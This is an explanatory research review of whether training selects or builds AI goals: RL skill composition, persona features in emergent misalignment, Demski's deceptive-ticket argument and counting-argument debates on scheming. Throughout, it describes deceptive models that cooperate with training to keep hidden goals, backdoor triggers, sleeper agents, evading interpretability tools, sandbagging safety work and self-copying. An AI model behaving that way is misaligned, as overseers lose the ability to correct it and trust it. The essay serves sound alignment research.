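Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can combine abilities a model already has. They taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, then used RL to train it on new combinations of two of these functions. The model learned these combinations and also got better at longer ones that never appeared in RL. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, RL did not improve performance on combined algebra problems unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some combined examples.

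*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then trained them with identical RL on problems that combined two to four operations. The table gives their single-attempt success rates before and after RL.

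| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the second row, all three models could do F and G almost perfectly before RL, and none solved any test problem in 64 attempts, but only Gemma improved with RL. The likely reason, which Qu found in the training logs, is that Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for RL to improve the model.

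The ability to combine skills is also limited. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills helped little with harder tasks that also required an operation the models had not learned.

### Rare or absent?

A language model normally gives every string of tokens some probability, so strictly speaking, no solution is absent from it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. "Absent" can therefore only mean that a solution is too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts, or that the model is no more likely than chance to produce it.

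A pass@256 of zero doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a benchmark with many such problems will include some that look unsolvable. Sun and colleagues' result is stronger because the model failed on a whole family of similar problems. It failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, or 12,800 in total, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000 with 95% confidence. That doesn't rule out the kind of rare success from which Gemma began learning.

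More sampling won't settle every case, because a model may often get each step of a solution right but almost never complete the whole solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in ten million attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete it 35% of the time. RL has then built a solution that is new in practice by selecting steps the model could already do.

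To tell these cases apart, Qu suggests testing each step separately and giving the model the first part of a solution to see whether it can finish. If the model can do the steps but not put them together, it lacks the combination. If it fails at a step on its own, it may lack the skill, but the failure doesn't prove this. When Qu's models learned F alone and then saw G only inside 300 combined examples, they scored close to zero on G by itself but used G correctly in some complete solutions.

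The source of new information also matters. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. When they added three rounds of fine-tuning, each on 20 worked solutions from a teacher, before further RL, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models'. RL was responsible for much of the new solutions' reliability, but the teacher supplied examples that the models had rarely or never found themselves.

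### Selecting a character

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. This is easier to explain if the model already has features for different kinds of character than if fine-tuning builds a separate habit for code. Strengthening the features for a malicious character would make insecure code more likely and also change the model's other answers.

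*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a feature for a "toxic persona" that becomes more active in misaligned models. Strengthening this feature made models misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. A small amount of fine-tuning on harmless data, even on an unrelated topic, could also reverse the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Changing a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

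A feature found only after a model has become misaligned may be a product of the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then found that they played a causal role, using random directions as a control. This is better evidence for selection because the directions were identified in advance.

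In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, generalize the idea by proposing that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking to an AI assistant is something like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Persona selection model*, argues that human-like behaviour is the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

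One objection is that almost any behaviour could belong to some imaginable character. If researchers choose the character after seeing the behaviour, "selection" explains very little. The theory also allows post-training to refine the Assistant, and enough refinement would amount to construction. A long RL run that rewards only results could, in principle, produce habits that no character in the pretraining data had.

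*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores the possibility that harmful fine-tuning, instead of selecting among a model's characters, weakens the model's ability to keep them distinct and consistent. It suggests testing this by repeating the harmful fine-tuning while training the model to preserve how its other characters answer questionnaires. If the Assistant still becomes harmful while the other characters stay intact, selection alone can produce the change.

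Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour or whether some of it has a source outside any character. The answer affects which candidates the counting argument should consider. They would be human-like characters if persona selection accounts for nearly all of the behaviour, but could include much stranger goals otherwise. The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the answer also affects how far developers can rely on shaping the Assistant, because a technique that changes only the character would not change any other source of goals.

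## Could an untrained network already contain a deceptive agent?

On the persona selection view, a model's possible goals come from what it learned in pretraining. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski considered whether a harmful candidate could be present even earlier, in the random weights. Under his main definition of deception (also known as scheming), which he took from Evan Hubinger, a deceptive agent searches for ways to achieve an objective different from the one it is being trained for. It cares about results beyond the current round of training, understands that training can change it, and cooperates to keep its objective.

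### Demski's argument

1. Developers train a network with some regime T, meaning a set of examples and a way of scoring answers.
2. A different regime, T′, would make the same network behave the same way on T's examples but harmfully on some others.
3. If training selects among candidates that initialization fixed, the candidate T′ would select is already there when the developers use T.
4. T never penalizes this candidate, because it scores well on T's examples. T may therefore select it too.

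Premise 2 is the safest. In a backdoor attack, someone adds poisoned examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger, while its other answers stay normal. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how training works. Demski devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis because he found the conclusion silly, but by the time he published it, he was no longer sure.

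T′ only has to produce a network that behaves well on T and badly somewhere else. The candidate in the argument could therefore be a crude trigger with no goal, and it doesn't have to meet Hubinger's whole definition.

### Methods that need a clean start

Demski challenged a family of safety proposals that work like mathematical induction. They rely on the assumption that the network isn't deceptive at first, and on an argument that each training step keeps it that way.

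The idea of a safe region that corrects its own errors comes from Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), which calls the region a broad basin of attraction. A corrigible agent helps people notice and fix its mistakes. Christiano argues that an agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would like that idea to improve. Small errors should therefore shrink over time, so developers only have to get close enough to begin with.

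Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a proposal that explicitly depends on where training starts. A strengthened version of the model oversees the model's own training. The oversight doesn't have to work on a model that is already bad enough, as long as training never passes through such a model. In one version, a trusted earlier copy searches the saved copies for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and training restarts from just before it. If the untrained network were already deceptive, there would be no earlier copy to restart from.

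Demski concluded that a proposal of this kind has to start the network outside the bad region and keep it outside. He thought most proposals focused on keeping it outside, perhaps on the assumption that random weights can't be actively deceptive.

### Kokotajlo's objections

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the comments. The first was that a deceptive ticket might be present and score just as highly as the benign ones, but be outnumbered by them, so that the network as a whole behaves well.

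The second was that T′ might be what makes the ticket deceptive. He compared this to brainwashing someone to become violent when they hear a codeword. The "ticket" is the person, who exists before the brainwashing but wouldn't react to the codeword without it.

Demski accepted that the first objection might deal with the starting case, if the mathematics works out for the particular safety method. A method that assumes there is no deception at all would still have a problem, because even an outnumbered deceptive ticket violates that assumption. He agreed that the second objection applies to the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would remove the worry there, but thought it applied less well to Wentworth's tangent-space version.

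Another commenter asked how much deception a network needs before it can interfere with training. The commenter argued that someone who lies badly gains nothing by lying, so SGD would not favor strengthening a faint tendency to deceive, and other small changes could reduce the loss without strengthening it. Demski agreed but said that the threshold will differ between training methods and that anyone who relies on a basin of attraction has to account for it.

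### A trigger in the three-neuron network

The network with three hidden neurons is small enough to check the premises directly. Let T be the training on (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) that changed neuron A's weights until it computed x₁ + x₂ and left neurons B and C unchanged.

Now let T′ add a fourth example, in which the input is (−1, 0) and the right answer is 10. Neuron A outputs zero on this input, while B and C output 2 each, so the untrained network outputs 4. Gradient descent changes the weights of B and C on x₁ from −2 to −5, which raises the network's output to 10. B and C still output zero on the first three examples, so T′ gives the same answers as T on all of T's data.

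Premise 2 therefore holds. The neurons that T′ uses are also present from the start, but the answer 10 is not, and training with T does not produce it. The network still answers 4 afterward. T does not penalize a network that answers 10, but it has no slope that leads to one. Premise 4 leaves out this difference between not penalizing a candidate and selecting it.

The example does support part of Demski's worry. The answer 4 was there before training, it doesn't fit the rule x₁ + x₂, and T never corrected it. Training can leave random behaviour in place on inputs where the training data don't affect the network's output. But that behaviour survives because nothing has shaped it, so there is no reason to expect it to serve a goal.

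### Four meanings of "present"

Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets are promising starting points that still need training. In the simplified setting of *Feature Purification* (2020), a neuron "wins" because its initial weights lean slightly towards a feature, and those weights then change as the neuron learns that feature. The same starting point could serve T or T′, so Kokotajlo's second objection applies.

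Even a ticket that would become deceptive if trained alone might not do so inside the full network. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, trained networks with four hidden neurons to imitate another network of the same size, and kept the initial weights of those that succeeded. They then placed these winning tickets in larger networks. With one extra random neuron, only about 65% of the runs succeeded.

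Martinelli and colleagues found that failures became rarer as networks widened, but far more slowly than they would if groups of neurons were independent tickets. With independent groups, a network with eight hidden neurons should almost never fail, because it contains 70 groups of four and its chance of failure would be at most a four-neuron network's chance raised to the 70th power. The actual decline is slower because groups share neurons and every neuron's gradient depends on the rest of the network.

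The strong lottery ticket proofs by Malach, Pensia and their colleagues apply to any target network with bounded weights, including a deceptive one. A wide enough random network therefore contains a deceptive agent, in the sense that some mask would reveal it. It also contains a benign counterpart and a good chess player. But specifying the mask for the deceptive agent takes about as much information as specifying the agent, and SGD generally has no tendency to strengthen that subnetwork while the other weights are attached.

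**Tangent-space functions.** This version worried Kokotajlo. In a comment quoted in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, he described training as discarding every ticket that scores less than perfectly and choosing one of the rest at random. A deceptive ticket with a perfect score would then be as likely to be chosen as any other ticket that remained.

The tangent space does contain such functions. In the three-neuron network, changing two weights by −3 gives the answer 10. But with a fixed kernel, SGD can only add a multiple of K(x, xᵢ) for each training example xᵢ to the initial function. Once the initial weights are set, exactly one function of this form gives the required outputs on all the examples, so SGD doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit. Training on T′ reaches a different function because the extra example adds another term. Here K is zero between (−1,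 0) and each of T's examples, so training on T can't change the answer there. Kokotajlo's second objection therefore works better in the tangent space than Demski expected. The random choice that Wentworth's post attributes to SGD happens when the initial weights are drawn.

Under **Bayesian sampling**, premise 3 fails because an untrained network computes only one function, which is almost certainly not a deceptive agent. But a version of premise 4 still holds. Some of the functions that fit T's data may be deceptive, and training could produce one of them, with a probability that depends on the prior, even if no deceptive agent was present at the start.

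| Version of selection | Is a deceptive agent present before training? | Does it affect behaviour? | Does T give SGD a reason to strengthen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning ticket | Only as a start that could develop either way | No | Only the start, which isn't deceptive |
| Strong ticket | Yes, under the right mask | No | Not in general |
| Tangent-space function | Yes, as a possible change to the weights | No | Only if T's examples push the weights that way |
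| Bayesian sample | Almost certainly not in this network | No | Not applicable |

The agent could be active from the start only if selection were more literal than in any of these versions. In his replies, Demski described an "ensemble learning hypothesis", in which a big network works as a collection of hypotheses that training sorts through. If all those hypotheses contributed to the output from the first step, a deceptive one would affect behaviour, and SGD could strengthen it whenever it predicted well. The three-neuron network works like this when only its output weights change. But when Zhong and Andreas trained only the readout of a random transformer, the model failed at modular addition. If random layers don't provide a usable adder, they are very unlikely to provide an agent that understands its own training.

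### How complex is an agent?

A random network might contain an edge detector by chance, as Wentworth thought, but a rough calculation suggests that the odds fall quickly for anything more complex. A 3 × 3 image filter has nine weights, and so 512 possible patterns of signs. If detecting a certain edge needs one particular pattern, a layer with 512 random filters has a 63% chance of including it. A part that needs 1,000 particular signs would appear once in about 10^301 draws. Many different arrangements could make an agent, which improves the odds, but the agent would still need a lot of specific structure.

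Hubinger's definition includes a search process, a lasting objective and knowledge of training. An untrained language model has not learned from any text, so it has no information about how developers train language models. In the Pythia model that Bayazit and colleagues studied, even a feature for plural nouns took about 2,000 training steps to appear, and an understanding of training would presumably take much longer.

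This argument is weaker against Demski's broader definitions of a dangerous system. He points out that an effective strategy can do harm without internal search, and a simple trigger needs very little structure. But he argues that a system that doesn't represent its objective explicitly has little reason to be misaligned in a consistent direction. A random trigger might cause a harmful output, but it is much less likely to produce a series of harmful actions toward the same end.

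### If training builds the agent

If training builds features, a deceptive agent has to develop during training. It is then easy to show that a randomly initialized network starts outside the bad region, so the basin argument mainly depends on its second half, showing that the network stays out. This doesn't make deception less likely, since T′ can build a harmful network as easily as it can select one. But the agent's parts would exist for some time before the agent does.

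That makes it useful to inspect models early in training. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger suggests checking for a precursor of deception instead of deception itself. For example, a tool could measure how far ahead a model plans, since a model that doesn't plan beyond the current task has less reason to protect its objective from training. This works only if deception can't arise without the precursor, and Hubinger notes that even a short-sighted model might cooperate with later versions of itself.

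Timing matters because a deceptive model may try to evade the tools. Hubinger thinks it could do so in simple ways, such as rarely thinking about deception. He suspects the only real chance of understanding such a model is to follow its training closely enough to see its plan to evade the tools form.

Behaviour alone would probably reveal the change too late. Nanda and colleagues' addition circuit was mostly in place before the network's answers improved, but they knew what to measure only because they had already worked out the finished algorithm. Nobody has a finished example of a naturally developed schemer to study in the same way. Researchers would also have to keep checking beyond the early phase, since language models continue to gain features long after their accuracy on a task levels off.

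### Starting from a pretrained model

Demski's premises are much more plausible when T is post-training, because a pretrained model already has working abilities that gradient descent can strengthen.

Gan and Isola compared untrained and pretrained networks in a small experiment on curves. The networks predicted the next value of a signal, and the researchers made 1,000 slightly noisy copies of each. Noise hardly changed the predictions of an untrained network. Copies of a network pretrained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes continued a curve in many different ways that resembled the training signals. Copies of a network pretrained only on straight lines nearly all continued it as a line. The candidates near a pretrained model therefore depend on its training data, which for language models includes many stories about liars and villains.

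A very small change to a network may be enough to bring out an ability it already has. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied adapters on 18 language models and separated each adapter's effect into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied. The constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, and 88% for traits such as answering in a given persona or language. They then trained a single constant vector for each layer, which gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary adapters and 62.0% without any.

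The constant part was less effective, at 74%, when the model had to learn an arbitrary cipher or lookup table that pretraining couldn't have taught it. The varying part alone also kept 61% of the improvement on the main tasks, so the constant part isn't the only way to get these gains. Still, if a pretrained model can already represent a scheming character, post-training might need only a small change to make that character the default.

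Demski anticipated a result like this in 2021. He predicted that fine-tuning GPT-3, then a leading language model, on people's ratings of answers would make it more helpful. He thought a large improvement should cause concern, because it would suggest that the model already had the information to give better answers and was close to having goals of its own. But he acknowledged that hidden information doesn't imply an inner optimizer, since an image classifier also has more information about images than its labels reveal. If a constant vector can improve a model's answers, that is good evidence of hidden ability but much weaker evidence of a hidden goal.

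A particular model may already contain a deceptive agent when post-training begins. A safety method that assumes no deception at the start therefore has to either test the pretrained model for it or begin during pretraining, while the assumption is still safe.

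## Do counting arguments about goals depend on how training works?

Training can produce a deceptive agent even if the untrained network contains nothing like one. According to the counting argument, it probably will, because most of the goals that lead to good behaviour in training are goals a schemer would have. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines this argument in detail in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a model that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

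### The argument step by step

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time whose results affect the reward. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could score well:

- A **training saint** wants what the developers reward, gold coins in this episode.
- A **misgeneralizer** wants something that nearly always comes with the reward, such as gold objects, if every gold object in training is a coin.
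- A **reward seeker** wants the reward itself.
- A **schemer** wants something beyond the episode, such as paperclips over all time, and collects coins now to gain power later.

The argument then runs:

1. Each of the first three kinds needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So there are more schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
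4. Other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The condition in step 2 is demanding because the model has to know that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and expect good performance now to bring it power later. Carlsmith thinks the first is likely for many systems but is much less sure of the other two. For example, scheming might fail to protect the model's goal because training keeps changing it anyway.

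The counting argument compares only models that already earn high reward. This partly avoids the mistake in a cruder argument, that training will probably produce a bad goal because most possible goals are bad. The cruder argument is like arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

Carlsmith still doesn't accept the step from 3 to 4, which he calls the strict counting argument. It would work if SGD were equally likely to reach every high-reward model, but schemers may differ as a class in ways that affect how likely SGD is to reach them. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate.

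He also shows how quickly training could overcome a large imbalance. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would cancel the imbalance. A large training run has far more steps. The 2^100 figure is invented, though, and something would still have to push SGD away from schemers.

He does find the "hazy" version of the counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid them all. He admits that this is informal. But the number of goals still affects the weight he assigns, since he wouldn't give as much to the idea that a model behaves well to get its developers a pay rise.

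### Does the route matter, or only the destination?

The counting argument compares finished models and leaves out how SGD reaches them. Carlsmith distinguishes such arguments from arguments about the path training takes. If Mingard and colleagues are right that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the networks that fit the data, the path hardly matters to the result. The path probably matters a lot in evolution. Wheels, for instance, may be hard to evolve because an organism has to develop them in small steps.

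Carlsmith discusses two arguments for scheming that depend on the path training takes. In the first, a model happens to develop an ambitious long-term goal that correlates with high reward. Once the model understands that it is in training, this goal gives it a reason to scheme. Developers could try to train such goals away before then, but they might not think to test for every one, and a model pretrained on text may understand its situation very early.

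In the second, the model comes to understand training while its goal is still imperfect, and SGD can raise the model's reward most easily by turning it into a schemer. The number of scheming goals matters again here, because if they are common, one of them is probably close to whatever goal the model already has.

Hubinger made a similar case in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk in which he considered both high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can end in very different models, whereas if it is low, they converge on essentially the same simple solution. He thought both were plausible but leaned slightly towards low path dependence. In both cases, he assumed that training is thorough enough that any successful model fully understands what the developers want.

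If training is highly path-dependent, a model starts by picking up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right because the coin is always on the right. Refining a substitute that already works brings diminishing gains, so the model's knowledge of the world improves faster than its goals. Eventually it knows what the developers want but doesn't fully act on that knowledge. Training could close this gap by making the model care about what the developers want, but specifying that exactly takes many corrections. Hubinger thinks it is easier to extend the existing goal into the distant future. A model that wants gold coins forever can use its existing planning ability to work out that it should cooperate for now.

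Carlsmith objects that SGD follows local slopes, so each small change towards scheming would have to raise the reward a little. Caring slightly more about the future might bring none of the benefit of scheming, just as no small change to neuron B in the three-neuron network affected the loss. He doesn't rule out a gradual route, since a network has so many weights to adjust. But other goals may be closer. A model with the goal of getting round gold objects needs only a small correction to pursue gold coins instead, and its habits are already aimed at the current episode.

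For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares finished models by simplicity and speed. A model that shares the developers' goal has to store that goal in full, however complicated it is, while a schemer can store any simple long-term goal and work out how to behave as it goes. Simplicity therefore favours schemers. Speed favours models that share the developers' goal, because a schemer has to reason from a goal such as making paperclips to good behaviour. Hubinger doubts that this advantage will help much, since developers build larger models so that they can do more computation. In one translation experiment, the smallest networks that fit the training data performed worst on new data.

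Carlsmith reaches the opposite conclusion about finished models. He argues that any capable model has to represent ideas such as honesty and human values, so a schemer saves only the little that is needed to make one of those ideas its goal. He expects the extra reasoning that scheming requires to outweigh this saving. He therefore thinks schemers are more likely if the path training takes matters, because SGD could then land on a scheming goal early and get stuck there.

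Hubinger's best guess is that training leads to deception in both worlds. He describes the size of the problem in "bits underwater", where each bit is a factor of two in favour of deceptive models. Developers might overcome ten bits fairly easily, but 10,000 could require a fundamental change in how they train models. He doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### A parallel argument for overfitting

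Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tried to show that the reasoning fails by using it to reach a false conclusion. A network overfits when it fits its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. Such a network can do anything on other inputs, while a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so by the same reasoning SGD should select one that overfits.

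They illustrate this with a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible input pairs and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the training examples. The share of these that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

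The counting argument fails even though networks can represent bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new images. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored under 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close by in weight space.

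Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we count a die's possible orientations instead of its six faces, the rule makes resting on a corner as likely as resting flat, though a die almost never rests on a corner. If we divide every question into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives everything a probability of one half. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

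Carlsmith replied in the comments on their essay with another story about Bob. In this one, the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. We would have been wrong to guess from the numbers that he went to the cinema, but that tells us little about whether he prefers Mexican food. Similarly, if counting leads us to the wrong conclusion about overfitting, that doesn't show that schemers are unlikely.

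Carlsmith argues that the overfitting result counts against scheming only if we know which property SGD favours and whether schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it might favour schemers. Belrose and Pope suggest smoothness. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a subtle sign that it can escape. This is the right kind of evidence to look for, but they give it only a sentence or two, and backdoor attacks show that networks can learn sharp triggers when this helps them fit the data.

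The overfitting parody defeats the strict argument, because it shows that an outcome isn't more likely just because more functions produce it. The hazy version is harder to refute, since its conclusion is only that we don't know enough to dismiss scheming. Belrose and Pope think it fails too, because people could once have made the same hazy case for overfitting. Carlsmith accepts the parallel but thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had the evidence.

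### Goals, functions or weights?

A counting argument also depends on what it counts. Carlsmith counts goals, but Belrose and Pope deny that goals are basic enough to count. They criticize "goal realism", the view that a model has a goal stored separately from a general planner that would pursue any goal it was given. They expect training to produce many context-dependent habits instead, because keeping a planner ready for every possible goal is inefficient. On their view, "goal" is a word people use to summarize the resulting behaviour.

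Even an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. In one thought experiment, a hospital program generates many treatment plans and chooses the one that another network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, the program would find ones that exploit flaws in the rating, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It would be unlikely to find a plan for blackmailing the hospital's managers, so searching harder for a high rating doesn't automatically make the rating a system's goal.

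Carlsmith answers that explicit goals often do explain human behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. He thinks that if future models plan as deliberately as people do, their goals will be real enough to discuss. He grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a looser sense.

Even if goals are real, their number depends on how we describe them. "Maximize paperclips" is one goal, but we could divide it into "maximize red paperclips", "maximize blue paperclips" and so on. That would multiply the number of scheming goals without making any model more likely to scheme. Carlsmith acknowledges that the set of possible goals may be infinite, so the argument needs a measure, which is a rule that gives each part of the set a size.

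Counting functions, as in the parody, avoids having to decide what a model wants. But it counts a function that almost every random network computes the same as one that almost none compute. Counting settings of the weights fixes this, because a function then counts for more if more settings produce it. This is also the closest of the three ways of counting to what training does, since SGD adjusts weights. The prior over functions and the volume hypothesis are both based on it.

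In the comments, Hubinger defended a more abstract counting argument, which counts computer programs written as endless strings of random bits. Suppose the shortest version of the intended goal takes 25 bits to specify, so one random string in 2^25 begins with it. Suppose also that it takes 10 bits to specify "pursue something in the long term" and another 20 to specify what. Any particular long-term goal then takes 30 bits and is less likely than the intended one. But if every setting of those last 20 bits gives a goal that leads to scheming, only the first 10 bits matter, and one string in 2^10 gives a schemer. Schemers as a group are then 2^15, or about 33,000, times as likely as the intended goal.

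The numbers are only an illustration, and Hubinger accepts that someone could dispute the assumption that a general long-term goal takes fewer bits than the intended one. Belrose objected that the method isn't neutral, because it halves a program's probability for every extra bit. She also saw no reason to expect results about abstract computers to carry over to neural networks.

Hubinger's method explains why the overfitting argument fails. Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A program that gives random answers can do anything on unseen sums, but it has to match the 992 training answers by luck. Each answer is one of 19,999 possibilities, or about 14.3 bits, so the chance of matching them all is about one in 2^14,000. The addition program needs only 1,000 bits to get every example right, which makes it far more likely.

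A capable schemer doesn't need that kind of luck, because if it understands what the developers want, it can use one strategy to behave correctly on every training example. Scheming differs from overfitting in this way, so networks' success at generalizing is only weak evidence against schemers. Hubinger argues that this success could even make scheming more likely, if scheming is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

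### Weighing goals instead of counting them

On the sampling account, the question is how much of the prior each goal has, and the number of goals matters only through the total:

odds of a schemer = (total prior weight of scheming goals that fit) / (total prior weight of other goals that fit)

Suppose 1,000 scheming goals and one intended goal all fit the training data perfectly. The intended goal has a prior weight of 2^−25. The table shows how the odds change with the weight of each scheming goal.

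| Weight of each scheming goal | Number of scheming goals | Odds of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−40 | 1,000 | 0.03 to 1 |
| 2^−35 | 1,000 | about 1 to 1 |
| 2^−30 | 1,000 | 31 to 1 |

The count is the same in every row, so it doesn't by itself determine which side wins. Having 1,000 scheming goals instead of one gives the schemers a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits. In the first row, each scheming goal starts 15 bits behind the intended one, so together they end up about five bits behind. In the last row, each starts only five bits behind, so together they end up about five bits ahead, or in Hubinger's terms, developers are five bits underwater.

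Weighing goals instead of counting them also solves the paperclip problem. Splitting a paperclip goal into red and blue versions turns one goal into two, but the two versions share the original weight, so the total stays the same.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris use a similar division for reinforcement learning. They separate a motivation's fitness, meaning how strongly it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, from how likely it was to arise in the first place. Counting arguments bear on the second factor, but so do simplicity, speed and what the model learned in pretraining.

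Counting arguments don't require all the candidates to fit equally well. If developers want a model to follow instructions but their scoring sometimes rewards breaking those instructions, the intended motivation loses fitness. In the first row of the table, a further factor of 2^10 in favour of the scheming goals would raise the odds from 0.03 to 31. But schemers may also lose fitness, for example by deliberately doing poor work on safety research or by trying to copy themselves elsewhere.

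Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to automatically select the fittest motivation. Current models often finish reinforcement learning without ever trying tricks that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. A model could also end up with several motivations that each apply in certain situations, which would make it hard to treat "the goal" as a single candidate.

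### Why nobody can fill in the weights

The change from 2^−40 to 2^−30 reverses the conclusion, and nobody knows the real weights nearly that accurately. To measure the weight of a goal, researchers would have to say which settings of the network's parameters produce a model that pursues it. They can't sort models by their behaviour in training, because a schemer and a training saint may give identical answers. They would need either a test that a schemer can't recognize or a reliable way to read goals from a model's internal activity.

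Measuring volume is also difficult. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M is one chance in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits, and its error is unknown. If researchers compared a schemer with an honest model by subtracting two estimates of that size, an error of one part in 80 million in either would be as large as the 15-bit difference in the first row. They would probably have to measure the difference directly.

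The sampling account doesn't provide the weights either. In Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, SGD and random sampling usually agreed on a function's probability to within a factor of ten, which would hardly affect a difference of 15 bits. But the two no longer matched when the labels were scrambled, and the rewards developers give language models contain many mistakes.

Post-training starts from a pretrained model, so the relevant prior over goals depends on the text the model was pretrained on, rather than on a distribution over random networks. On the persona selection view, human-like characters would have most of the weight and paperclip maximizers very little, but characters who lie for the sake of long-term goals are common in fiction.

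*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is similarly cautious. It argues that several goals can be consistent with the training rewards, and that the biases of the training process determine which one results. It identifies three factors behind deceptive alignment and treats the emergence of undesirable long-term goals as the most uncertain. It adds that a model might have harmless short-term goals in some contexts and dangerous long-term ones in others, so even weighting each goal correctly might not be enough.

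Hubinger has turned to experiments for this reason. In the same comments, he cited his work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Later training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, which counts against the idea that training automatically removes such reasoning. But a critic in the thread pointed out that the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, so the result is very little evidence of how much prior weight it would have had otherwise.

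### Do repeated training runs generalize alike?

Repeating a training run with a different random seed changes the initial weights, the order of the data or both. If the runs generalize differently, that might seem to show that the training path matters.

Hubinger's talk cites a 2019 experiment in which McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, several times on the same data. Some of the models performed alike on new kinds of examples, but others differed greatly. Hubinger also cites reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed with one random seed and learn almost nothing with another. He cites grokking as an example of consistent results, because the networks reliably end up with an exact algorithm.

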